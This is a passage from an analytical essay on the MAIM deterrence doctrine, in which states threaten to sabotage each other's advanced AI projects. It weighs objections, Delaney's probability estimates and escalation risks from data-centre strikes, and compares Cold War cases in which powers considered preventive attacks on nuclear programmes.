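Abecassis has a better objection, which is that a state could approach the line in small steps, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Suppose AI does 95% of the research at 100 times human speed and people do the remaining 5% at the usual speed. A project that used to take 100 weeks would then take 5 weeks of human work and just under one week of AI work, which is about 17 times faster. The state still wouldn't have crossed the line, because the research isn't fully automated. The same would be true if it cut the human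 share to 1%, which would make the project about 50 times faster than it was without AI.

By late 2026 this difficulty had arisen in practice. AI was doing a steadily growing share of the leading companies' research, and rival governments had no obvious point at which to object. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a red line can be vague, as many laws are when they require people to be "reasonable". But courts decide what "reasonable" means after hearing both sides, and no court will decide what a vague red line means for the United States and China.

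Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the plan for getting them circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but it needs inspections to know which projects are dangerous. It could threaten something else, but that would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could start with vague red lines and clarify them through talks. That might work if the talks began early, while neither side had much to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is somewhat more hopeful, because governments can deliberately improve their ability to monitor and sabotage rival projects.

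Abecassis would rather move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor both more easily than research methods. But countries would then give up many benefits of advanced AI, so the result would look more like a moratorium than the supervised progress that MAIM is meant to allow.

### Whether the balance would be stable

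Some critics go further and deny that MAIM leads to a stable balance. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual restraint under MAD is a Nash equilibrium because a state that launches its missiles brings about its own destruction. Under MAIM, these critics argue, a state that races to build advanced AI risks only the loss of a project and might gain unprecedented power. If that power is infinitely valuable, any chance of gaining it outweighs any finite penalty, so every state races.

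The argument is more persuasive if the prize is large but finite. If the prize is infinite, extinction could equally count as an infinite loss, and then the calculation gives no answer. In the earlier example, a state preferred the slower method as long as sabotage of a recursion worked more than 65% of the time. If dominance is worth 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold rises to 96.5%. Abecassis similarly argues that leaders who think everything is at stake won't give up for fear of a delay.

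Hendrycks and Khoja don't address the version of the objection in which the prize is infinite. They say that in practice no state would seek dominance at all costs if it expected a robust response, and that MAIM has to last only some years, until governments can build something they can verify. In the first claim, they assume what the critics deny. The danger of losing control, which Hendrycks and Khoja raise elsewhere, is a better defence. Suppose a recursion that nobody sabotages is as likely to end in disaster as in dominance, and the disaster is as bad as dominance is good. The attempt is then worth nothing on average, so even weak sabotage is enough to deter it. MAIM's stability therefore depends a good deal on whether governments believe their own scientists' warnings.

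The temptation to sabotage could also upset the balance. Suppose a rival's dominance would do you 100 units of harm, and a covert cyberattack that does you 5 units of harm would prevent it 70% of the time. The attack is worthwhile if you think there is more than about a 7% chance that the rival is secretly racing, and few governments could be sure enough of each other to put the chance below that.

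The most likely result might then be constant low-level sabotage. Abecassis has seen this in tabletop exercises, where the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other in secret. Both kept progressing, but more slowly, and he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. The exercises are a small sample, but they are consistent with Root's one-shot game for RAND, in which mutual sabotage was the dominant result. Constant sabotage would be stable in a way, though far from the orderly restraint that MAIM is meant to produce.

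The balance could also deteriorate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that better security may make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. Only missile strikes would then be left, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state which hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and that others could then consider sterner measures. But a government may harden its projects just to keep out criminals and spies, since a network that Beijing's hackers can enter is probably open to other hackers as well.

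### Delaney's 25%

In his later article for IAPS, Delaney put rough probabilities on the argument, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China reacts. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

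The 70% is a forecast that Chinese awareness will grow. It looks high as an estimate of current awareness, since most specialists doubt that Beijing sees AGI as decisive, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". China may also notice too late if AI advances too fast, and the American lead may never become large enough to fear if AI advances slowly.

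On the second step, Delaney thinks a government will take great risks to preserve its sovereignty, and that American promises would do little to calm it. It might help a little if the United States promised to build into its AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and a duty to block any successor that lacked the rule. China might also hold back from sabotage because it feared escalation or expected to catch up by stealing the American models. A war over Taiwan would make sabotage more likely, because attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

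The third step depends largely on whether Americans care enough about dominance to fight for it. Delaney doubts that they do, and thinks China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But American politicians may not want to look weak, and they may not take the threat seriously, since China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action.

The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The last column gives the chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down. Delaney doesn't calculate this chance, but his figures imply it.

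| Chances at the three steps | US backs down | Sabotage, but US carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney's: 70%, 60%, 60% | 25% | 17% |
| China less worried: 40%, 60%, 60% | 14% | 10% |
| China less willing to act: 70%, 30%, 60% | 13% | 8% |
| US less willing to back down: 70%, 60%, 30% | 13% | 29% |
| US less willing, so China more cautious: 70%, 40%, 30% | 8% | 20% |

Halving either the second figure, China's willingness to act, or the third, the United States' willingness to give way, halves the chance that the United States backs down. However, a confrontation becomes less likely if China is less willing to act and more likely if the United States is less willing to give way, even when China grows more cautious as a result.

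Multiplying Delaney's three figures doesn't require the steps to be "largely independent", as he describes them, because each figure already assumes that the previous steps have happened. The product is correct if the figures are. Dependence matters when someone changes one figure without adjusting the others. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. A belief that superintelligence will be decisive could also raise the first two figures and lower the third, because Americans who shared that belief would be more reluctant to give up superintelligence.

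On Delaney's own assumptions, the chance that MAIM slows AI in one way or another is higher than 25%. He presents that figure as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but by his definition that delay has already happened once China's sabotage succeeds, which has a probability of 42%. The calculation also misses the outcome that deterrence is meant to produce. If the United States held back because it feared sabotage, China would never need to attack, so the second step would not occur. Nobody has estimated how much higher than 25% the chance is.

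### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues make two claims that are easy to confuse. They claim that states already live under a threat of mutual sabotage, or soon will, and that states should preserve this condition and build on it. Their wording of the first claim varies. Their paper says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI powers, while their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says only that "we may soon enter" it. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper admitted that it could have been clearer.

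Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is both a prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects and a recommendation that they use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Either could be right without the other. States might be unable to avoid sabotaging each other's projects, and the world might be worse for it. Or governments might ignore the idea today even though they would be wise to adopt it. As of December 2026, the prediction is only partly supported. Data centres are clearly vulnerable, and American analysts have discussed attacking Chinese ones, but no government has publicly adopted MAIM or said what kind of AI research it would answer with sabotage.

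To judge the recommendation, Delaney compares a world where MAIM leads to nuclear war, one where it produces a joint slowdown, and one where the United States races without interference. Suppose that, from an American point of view, a future under American dominance is worth 100 and one shared with China is worth 80 if somebody solves alignment, while failure to solve it and nuclear war are both worth 0. If racing gives a 50% chance of solving alignment and a slowdown gives 80%, racing is worth 50 and the slowdown is worth 64. MAIM is then better if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below about 22%. If the shared future is worth only 60, the slowdown is worth 48, and racing is better even if MAIM carries no risk of war.

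People who disagree about those numbers will want opposite policies. Those who prefer MAIM would put data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and stop it without missiles. Those who prefer an American victory would harden the data centres and promise severe retaliation for any attack. Mazarr also wants hardened systems, but as part of a policy of restraint. Delaney finds some common ground in research on alignment and on verifying an agreement, which would be useful whichever side is right.

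## How a limited strike could grow into a nuclear war

The escalation ladder behind MAIM works only if a state can escalate one step, stop, and have its rival understand that it has stopped. A conventional strike on a data centre might kill a few dozen people and damage no nuclear weapons. It could lead to nuclear war only if the two governments then made several more bad decisions, probably in a hurry.

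### The strike option in the CNAS report

In an August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes divides the contest over AGI into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. If China were about to reach AGI first, Stokes argues that Washington should consider striking the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before the system was finished.

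A strike on an unfinished system would fall in the second phase. By the third, bombing would be less worthwhile, because China could have copied the system to other sites and could use it to plan a response. But Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. American leaders could then bomb a project that was years from success or had already succeeded.

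Stokes writes that bombing would cross "a major threshold" in relations between the two countries, as Wilkins reports. He wants officials to weigh the risk of a general war when they choose targets and weapons. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify bombing.

The South China Morning Post's story on the event also quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington. Hartung warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and thought it extremely reckless to strike data centres over how China might use them in future. The Chinese-language news site Huaqiao Wang (华侨网) repeated his criticism. Stokes could fairly reply that he had asked for a study, and that officials who have thought about a strike beforehand may be less likely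 to order a foolish one.

But a public study also affects the other side. Huaqiao Wang's article conceded that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but said that discussing strikes so openly would poison the atmosphere. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, took the proposal as a sign that the Americans were getting desperate. A Chinese officer who has read about the proposal may be quicker to see an unexplained failure at a data centre as the start of an attack.

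### When the victim misreads the attack

Suppose American agents plant malware to sabotage a training run in a Chinese data centre. The malware spreads through shared software into a military network, and some missile-warning screens go blank. Officers in Beijing expect a major American attack to begin by disabling their warning systems, and they cannot know that the Americans only meant to sabotage the training run.

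Before the screens failed, say, the officers put the chance that the United States was preparing a major attack at 1%. They think such an attack would cause a failure like this 80% of the time, while minor sabotage or an ordinary fault would cause one only 4% of the time. They should now put the chance of a major attack at 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0396), or about 17%. A major attack is still unlikely, but few governments would ignore a 17% chance of one. China might send its missile launchers out of their bases, and American satellites would detect them leaving.

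Washington could call Beijing to explain, but to be believed it would have to admit the sabotage, and it probably chose malware to avoid doing so. Beijing would still have reason to doubt the explanation, because an American government about to attack would also say that it had only meant to spoil a training run. Bombing is easier to explain, because the attacker can announce its targets and say when it has finished, but it also kills people and humiliates the victim in public.

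AI could leave less time to correct a mistake. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes fears of "flash wars" and of autonomous weapons that escalate a conflict by acting so fast. It also describes the worry that defence planners will rely on brittle systems whose reasoning they can't inspect. If such a system produced the 17% figure, an officer might not know that it rested on somebody's guess that ordinary faults look like this only 4% of the time. If they actually looked like this 20% of the time, the chance of an attack would be about 4%.

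Governments have had serious misunderstandings of this kind without going to war. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government blamed an outdated map, but many people in China never believed that explanation. China broke off military talks with the United States and allowed protests outside American diplomatic buildings, but it took no military action. But the embassy was thousands of miles from China, and nobody in Beijing had reason to think that an attack on the mainland would follow. China would find it much harder to treat the bombing of a data centre on its own territory as an isolated event.

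### Data centres that also serve armies and banks

An attack can also do more than its planners intended. Suppose Chinese saboteurs cut the power to an American site that trains a leading AI model but also handles supply orders for the Pentagon and payments for thousands of companies. Beijing thinks it has stopped one training run, but officials in Washington learn that military deliveries have stalled and that people can't buy groceries, and they conclude that China has attacked the armed forces and the economy. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to severe non-nuclear attacks, explicitly including attacks on civilian infrastructure.

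Iran's strikes in the Gulf showed how easily this can happen. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon splits each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates and was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. The buildings lost power, and water used to put out fires damaged some of them.

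According to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, Iran attacked the data centers in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because the US military used it. That doesn't explain why Iran attacked the two sites in the Emirates, which were the ones hit directly.

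The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. Iran justified the attack on military grounds, but the known harm fell mostly on civilians, who had trouble with banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery.

The Gulf strikes are weak evidence about what would happen between two nuclear powers. Iran and the countries it hit have no nuclear weapons, and Iran was already in a war in which its nuclear programme was a target. American forces were already bombing Iran, so it is hard to identify any response to the data-centre strikes in particular. The strikes also hit no buildings on American soil. Most American and Chinese data centres are at home, and Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that this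 protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. China and the United States would each have to attack the other's homeland to do what Iran did in the Emirates.

The institute also considers a future in which much of the economy depends on a few dozen huge sites. An attacker would then find it even harder to damage an AI project without damaging everything else. Companies could reduce the danger by training AI models in separate buildings, away from payment systems and military work, but a rival would then know exactly where to strike.

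### Fear of losing the weapons

Suppose American aircraft set out to bomb data centres deep inside China. To get there safely, they destroy radars and command posts along the way, some of which also serve China's missile forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American pilot who destroys a launcher may not know which kind of warhead it carried. Chinese leaders, who already suspect that American AI can find their mobile launchers, now have to decide whether the Americans are only bombing data centres or beginning to disarm China.

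China would have less reason than is usually feared to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them, because American missile submarines would survive a Chinese strike and could retaliate. Suppose China would lose 80 by launching first. If it waited, it would lose 100 if the Americans then disarmed it and nothing if they didn't. Launching makes sense only if the chance of a disarming attack is above 80%. At the 17% in the earlier example, waiting is far better, with an expected loss of 17 rather than 80.

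China would probably do something less drastic. It might scatter its launchers, give local officers more authority to fire, or prepare to launch as soon as its sensors detected incoming missiles. Each precaution would make the weapons harder to destroy but also make a mistaken launch more likely. They might also provoke the attack China feared, by tempting the United States to strike before all the launchers had scattered.

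This fear depends on what leaders believe, as Mueller and Brundage both stress in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. The technical case for it is poor. Delaney's IAPS article considers some very speculative methods, including tiny AI-guided drones that would jam missiles' launch mechanisms, but he still expects an attack on the whole arsenal to leave potentially dozens of warheads working. If the Chinese government agreed with him, it would not need to act at once, but it might disagree if it had just watched its air defences collapse.

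Russia's response to a recent attack on its nuclear forces is mildly reassuring. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed several bombers that were part of those forces, and Russia responded with conventional weapons. But Russia could spare the bombers because it still had hundreds of missiles on land and at sea, and it had no reason to think Ukraine could destroy the rest. China has a smaller arsenal than Russia and would be facing a much stronger attacker.

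### Bidding in risk

Governments may also raise the danger on purpose. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, explained why in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe because it would be suicidal, but a threat to do something that *might* start one is much easier to believe. Schelling compared this to two people in a boat. If one threatens to tip it over unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat, the second may well row.

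A crisis can therefore turn into an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. Suppose that getting its way is worth V to a government, that a nuclear war would cost it D, and that giving in is worth 0. If it expects the rival to give in as long as war doesn't break out first, it should be willing to run a risk r as long as (1 − r)V is greater than rD. The highest risk it should accept is

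V / (V + D).

The table shows the limit for a China that believes its independence is at stake and for an American government in three situations. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Government | V | D | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, defending its independence | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| United States, defending its lead in AI | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| United States, with a shield that halves its losses | 20 | 50 | 29% |
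| United States, convinced that China's AI would kill everyone | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the first two rows, China outbids the United States because it cares more, even if the United States is stronger in every other way. This is why Fearon thinks a weaker nuclear state can resist a much richer one. Military strength still matters if it reduces D, as it does in the third row, though not quite enough for the United States to outbid China.

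After an American raid on Chinese data centres, for example, China might put its nuclear forces on alert and demand that the United States stop its own AI project. The United States might respond by putting bombers in the air, and China might then fire a missile into the empty ocean near Guam. None of these steps would do much damage, but each would make an accident or a panicked decision more likely, and the government willing to accept less risk is supposed to give in first.

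The fourth row matters most for pivotal acts. A government that expects a rival's AI to kill everyone has little reason to give in, because it thinks giving in is as bad as nuclear war. If China also believes it is fighting for survival, both limits are high and the auction could last a long time. People who argue that everything depends on AI may persuade a government to take the danger seriously, but they may also persuade it to run a 50% risk of nuclear war.

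Neither side knows the other's limit, and both have reason to exaggerate their own. These limits can also change during the crisis. Once bombs have killed people in China, Chinese leaders have to worry about looking weak at home, so V goes up. The same would happen in Washington after the first retaliation.

Even a government with a fixed limit might go past it. If each new step carries a 2% risk of war, the American government in the second row reaches its 17% limit after about nine steps. But by then it has survived those nine, and the tenth adds only another 2% risk, an average loss of 2. If there is more than about a 10% chance that China will give in next, the tenth step looks worthwhile. Over thirty steps that each looked reasonable, the total risk of war would be 45%.

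### Reasons to expect restraint

History gives some reason to think a limited strike would stay limited. Evan Luard, a British diplomat and scholar, surveyed wars since 1400 and found none that had started by accident. Pre-emptive wars are also rare: in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three among the 67 wars between states since 1816. Leaders who fear an attack usually wait, ask questions or back down, because starting a war is a large decision that is hard to make by accident.

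India and Pakistan are a better comparison than Iran. In May 2025 the two nuclear powers struck each other's territory, including air bases, with missiles and drones, and agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Neither used a nuclear weapon, but they had fought several times before, and both had some idea of what the other would tolerate. China and the United States have never bombed each other's homeland, so they would be learning each other's limits during the crisis.

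The obvious response for a state whose data centre has been bombed is to bomb one of the attacker's. Schelling thought that rivals who can't negotiate often settle on a limit that both can recognise without discussing it, and "only data centres" might be one. But the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, so China could lose its whole AI industry in such an exchange while America still had most of its own. China might therefore decide to hit something other than data centres.

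The historical record is also weaker evidence about nuclear war than about war in general. Suppose nuclear powers have been through twenty serious crises, each with a 10% risk of nuclear war. They would still have had a 12% chance of avoiding nuclear war in all twenty. The record makes a risk that high unlikely, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible. And none of those crises involved a weapon that leaders thought might soon neutralize their nuclear deterrent.

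Suppose four more things have to happen after a raid on a data centre before anyone uses a nuclear weapon: the victim retaliates against the attacker's homeland, the fighting spreads to both countries' armed forces, the fighting damages nuclear forces or warning systems, and a leader decides to launch. If each has a 30% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is 0.8%. But anger and confusion would probably make each step more likely than the one before. If the chances are 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the chance of all four is 3.6%.

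In the earlier example of a state that expected to lose everything, a raid was worthwhile if the risk of nuclear war was below about 4%. At 3.6%, a calculating government would order the raid. If each of the four chances were ten percentage points higher, the risk would be 8.4% and the raid would be a terrible mistake. No intelligence agency could measure these chances accurately enough to tell the two cases apart. Leaders will also be more willing to order a strike if they are confident that it will stay limited.

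## Great powers that considered preventive attack and held back

In three Cold War cases, a nuclear power considered or threatened an attack to stop a rival from acquiring nuclear weapons, but did not carry it out. Some of the reasons for holding back would apply to AI and others would not.

### The American monopoly and Russell's threat

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that interest in preventive war was surprisingly widespread in Washington until about 1954. Officials expected to lose first the monopoly and then, once the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and long-range bombers, the ability to fight a war without sacrificing American cities.

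Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and peace campaigner, made the best-known proposal for using the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat, though people often say he wanted to bomb the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Under his proposal, the West would demand that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American scheme to put atomic energy under international control, and would threaten war if it refused. Russell's larger aim was a world government with enough force to keep the peace.

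He predicted that once Russia had a store of atomic bombs, it would make demands in China, Persia and Greece that America might risk war to resist, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes* (1947). In a talk at Westminster School in London in November 1948, he ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst as Soviet agreement, a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a war afterwards, and surrender.

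Nigel Lawson, later a British chancellor, heard the talk as a student and remembered it as a call for a nuclear strike. Blitz replies that Lawson had forgotten the condition. The mathematician John von Neumann set no conditions: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

The condition matters less than Blitz suggests. Suppose a war would do 30 units of harm while only the West had atomic bombs, and 100 once both sides had them. Russell later put the odds of war at six to four, so the expected harm from waiting would be 60. The expected harm from a threat would be at most 30, and less if Moscow might give in. But an attack without warning would also do only 30 units of harm, so anyone who accepted these numbers would prefer even that to waiting. If the chance of a later war were only 20%, the expected harm from waiting would be 20. An immediate attack would then be a mistake,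 and the threat would make sense only if the chance of Moscow giving in were more than one in three. Russell admitted in a 1959 interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

Russell's plan is the closest historical parallel to a pivotal act, since it would have used a short technological lead to bring a dangerous technology under lasting control. The arguments for both have the same weakness, because someone who is pessimistic enough about waiting can justify almost any attack. Either Russell's 60% estimate was too high, or the less likely outcome occurred.

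### Why Truman and Eisenhower did not attack

While only the United States had atomic bombs, it had too few to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and it didn't know how long its monopoly would last. It had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and nearly 300 by June 1950. In May 1949 a military committee reported that even atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely.

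Some officials still wanted to attack the Soviet Union. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned his remarks. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

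NSC-68, the paper that set out American strategy in April 1950, had already rejected a preventive attack. It said that bombing alone would probably not make Moscow surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. In a passage that Blitz quotes, it added that many Americans would find a surprise attack "repugnant" and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". It also argued that, even after a victory, a satisfactory international order would be harder to build because so many people abroad would think the war unjust.

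American leaders considered preventive war again after the Soviet Union began testing thermonuclear weapons. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. The following year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would violate the country's principles. By the end of 1954 the Eisenhower administration had rejected preventive war in its official strategy.

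The commitment problem was real in this case, because the shift in power was large, American leaders saw it coming, and no Soviet promise could have reassured them. They held back mainly because a war would probably have lost them Western Europe, which they most wanted to protect. It is hard to tell how much the moral objection added, because nobody had to choose between morality and an easy victory. The United States could also build more weapons instead of going to war. Its military budget more than tripled in the early 1950s, which kept it well ahead for another decade.

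### Kennedy and China's bomb

By 1963 China was close to its first nuclear test. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to show that President Kennedy seriously considered stopping it. He expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s and thought a nuclear China would endanger the American position in Asia. His officials feared that other Asian governments would move closer to Beijing, and that India and perhaps Japan would want bombs of their own.

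In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, conventional air strikes on nuclear facilities, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, who was known for favoring aggressive bombing, wrote in his covering memo that overt force was "unrealistic". He saw that China might not keep to a test ban even if the United States forced it to sign one, a commitment problem that an attack would not solve. He thought Soviet help might determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

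Kennedy therefore approached Moscow. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was there negotiating a test ban treaty, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", since countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. He could also hardly plot with Americans against another communist state. Kennedy had considered giving up a planned NATO missile force that Moscow hated, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

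Kennedy then looked at options that didn't need Soviet help. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly as far as Baotou, a nuclear site deep inside China, without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

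### What changed between 1963 and 1964

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, was the most effective opponent of an attack. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach America. He thought China wanted a deterrent and would remain cautious. In April 1964 he completed a second study, on attacking the programme. He estimated that an attack would delay it by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. He also noted that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that the United States might not have found all the targets.

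McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, was still drawn to using force, and he thought this argument "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens of the government's arms control agency argued that Robert Johnson had underestimated the danger. He thought that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China, and that an attack would do more to discourage other countries from building bombs than Robert Johnson allowed.

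On 15 September 1964 President Johnson accepted his advisers' view that a Chinese test would be better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would reconsider military action if China and the United States were already fighting. Ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador again, but the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was running as the candidate of peace in a presidential election weeks away. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

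Fallout from the test showed that the Americans had misunderstood the programme. They had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium, and Baotou had no such reactor. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory bomb material in January 1964, while Robert Johnson was saying that the plant might be impossible to complete. Johnson had considered a covert raid the most politically feasible kind of attack, and he thought Baotou was the site that a sabotage team might be able to destroy. A raid there could have killed many people without damaging the plant that supplied the bomb's uranium.

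The shift in power looked small and slow once somebody studied it, and this explains the decision better than bad intelligence does. Bad intelligence doesn't explain much because officials knew only that their information had gaps, not that they had the wrong plant. The view that the shift would be small and slow turned out to be right. In 1965 the US Navy warned that China might be able to fire missiles from submarines within a few years, but China didn't test-launch one until the early 1980s.

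The outcome also depended on who was president. Kennedy probably never saw the first of Robert Johnson's studies, and he died before the second was finished. Burr and Richelson think nobody can know whether he would have attacked.

### Moscow's turn in 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao Zedong meant to deter further Soviet pressure, but that Soviet leaders saw an aggressive neighbour. Because China had attacked while it was much weaker than the Soviet Union, they had reason to worry about what it would do with a larger arsenal.

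Moscow threatened China while offering to negotiate over the border. In June Soviet bombers practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. American officials had sounded out the Soviet Union about action against China's nuclear programme six years earlier.

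Much less is known about the argument in Moscow than about the one in Washington. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in his memoirs that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to remove the Chinese threat for good, and that another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned against it. But the memoirs are controversial. Burr (2001), who published many of the American records, leaves open whether Davydov was testing the American reaction to a real plan or helping to frighten China.

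American officials also disagreed about how likely a Soviet strike on China was. The State Department put the chance at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Its analysts warned that the Soviet Union might miss some of China's weapons, that China could rebuild, and that the attack might start a long war or even an all-out one. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such questions lightly. In late August, American intelligence saw the Soviet air force in the Far East stop flying, which can signal preparation for an attack.

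If Moscow mainly wanted to frighten China, it succeeded, perhaps more than it intended. On 27 August the director of the CIA told the press that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. China had ignored earlier threats, but it took this one seriously and agreed to talks. Its leaders then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. They fled Beijing in mid-October, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so.

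Gerson counts this as a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a country to negotiate. But China agreed only to discuss the border. It kept its nuclear programme and tested two more devices that September. Under MAIM, a threat would have to make a rival abandon the project it valued most, which is a much larger concession than agreeing to border talks.

The most plausible reason for Soviet restraint is that the Soviet Union stood to lose too much in a war with China. China's few nuclear weapons added to the likely losses, but Gerson finds that China had little confidence in them and relied mainly on its huge population and its readiness for a long conventional war. A strike on China's nuclear sites would have left both intact.

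### Japan's two years of oil

Japan, by contrast, chose to attack in 1941. That summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off the oil Japan depended on. Japan had reserves for roughly two years. America was also building warships so quickly that the Japanese navy would fall from about 70% of the size of the American navy in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. In November Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing.

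Japanese leaders knew that the United States was far stronger and made more than ten times as much steel. They hoped to cripple the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and fight well enough to make the United States accept a compromise. They could have avoided war by giving up much of what they had conquered in China. But they expected any concession to bring further demands once Japan was weaker, a commitment problem that Japan's own aggression had largely created.

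Japan attacked in 1941 even though it expected war to do at least as much harm as the harm that deterred Washington in 1950. Its leaders thought that peace would ruin Japan too, and they expected this to happen by a particular date, whereas Lyndon Johnson faced no such deadline. Pearl Harbor later became an argument against preventive attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy opposed a surprise air strike on Cuba partly because it would look like Pearl Harbor, with the United States as the attacker.

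### How far the cases carry over to AI

The speed of AI makes the record of restraint less reassuring. In 1964 the United States could let China have the bomb because the consequences were many years away. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead within months could not make that argument, and it might not have time to find out whether its fears were justified. Robert Johnson started work in the autumn of 1962 and had a first draft by June 1963. Those eight or so months are as long as the highest current estimate of the American lead over China in AI. If Kennedy had faced a six-month deadline, he would have had to decide before anyone had written down the case against attacking.

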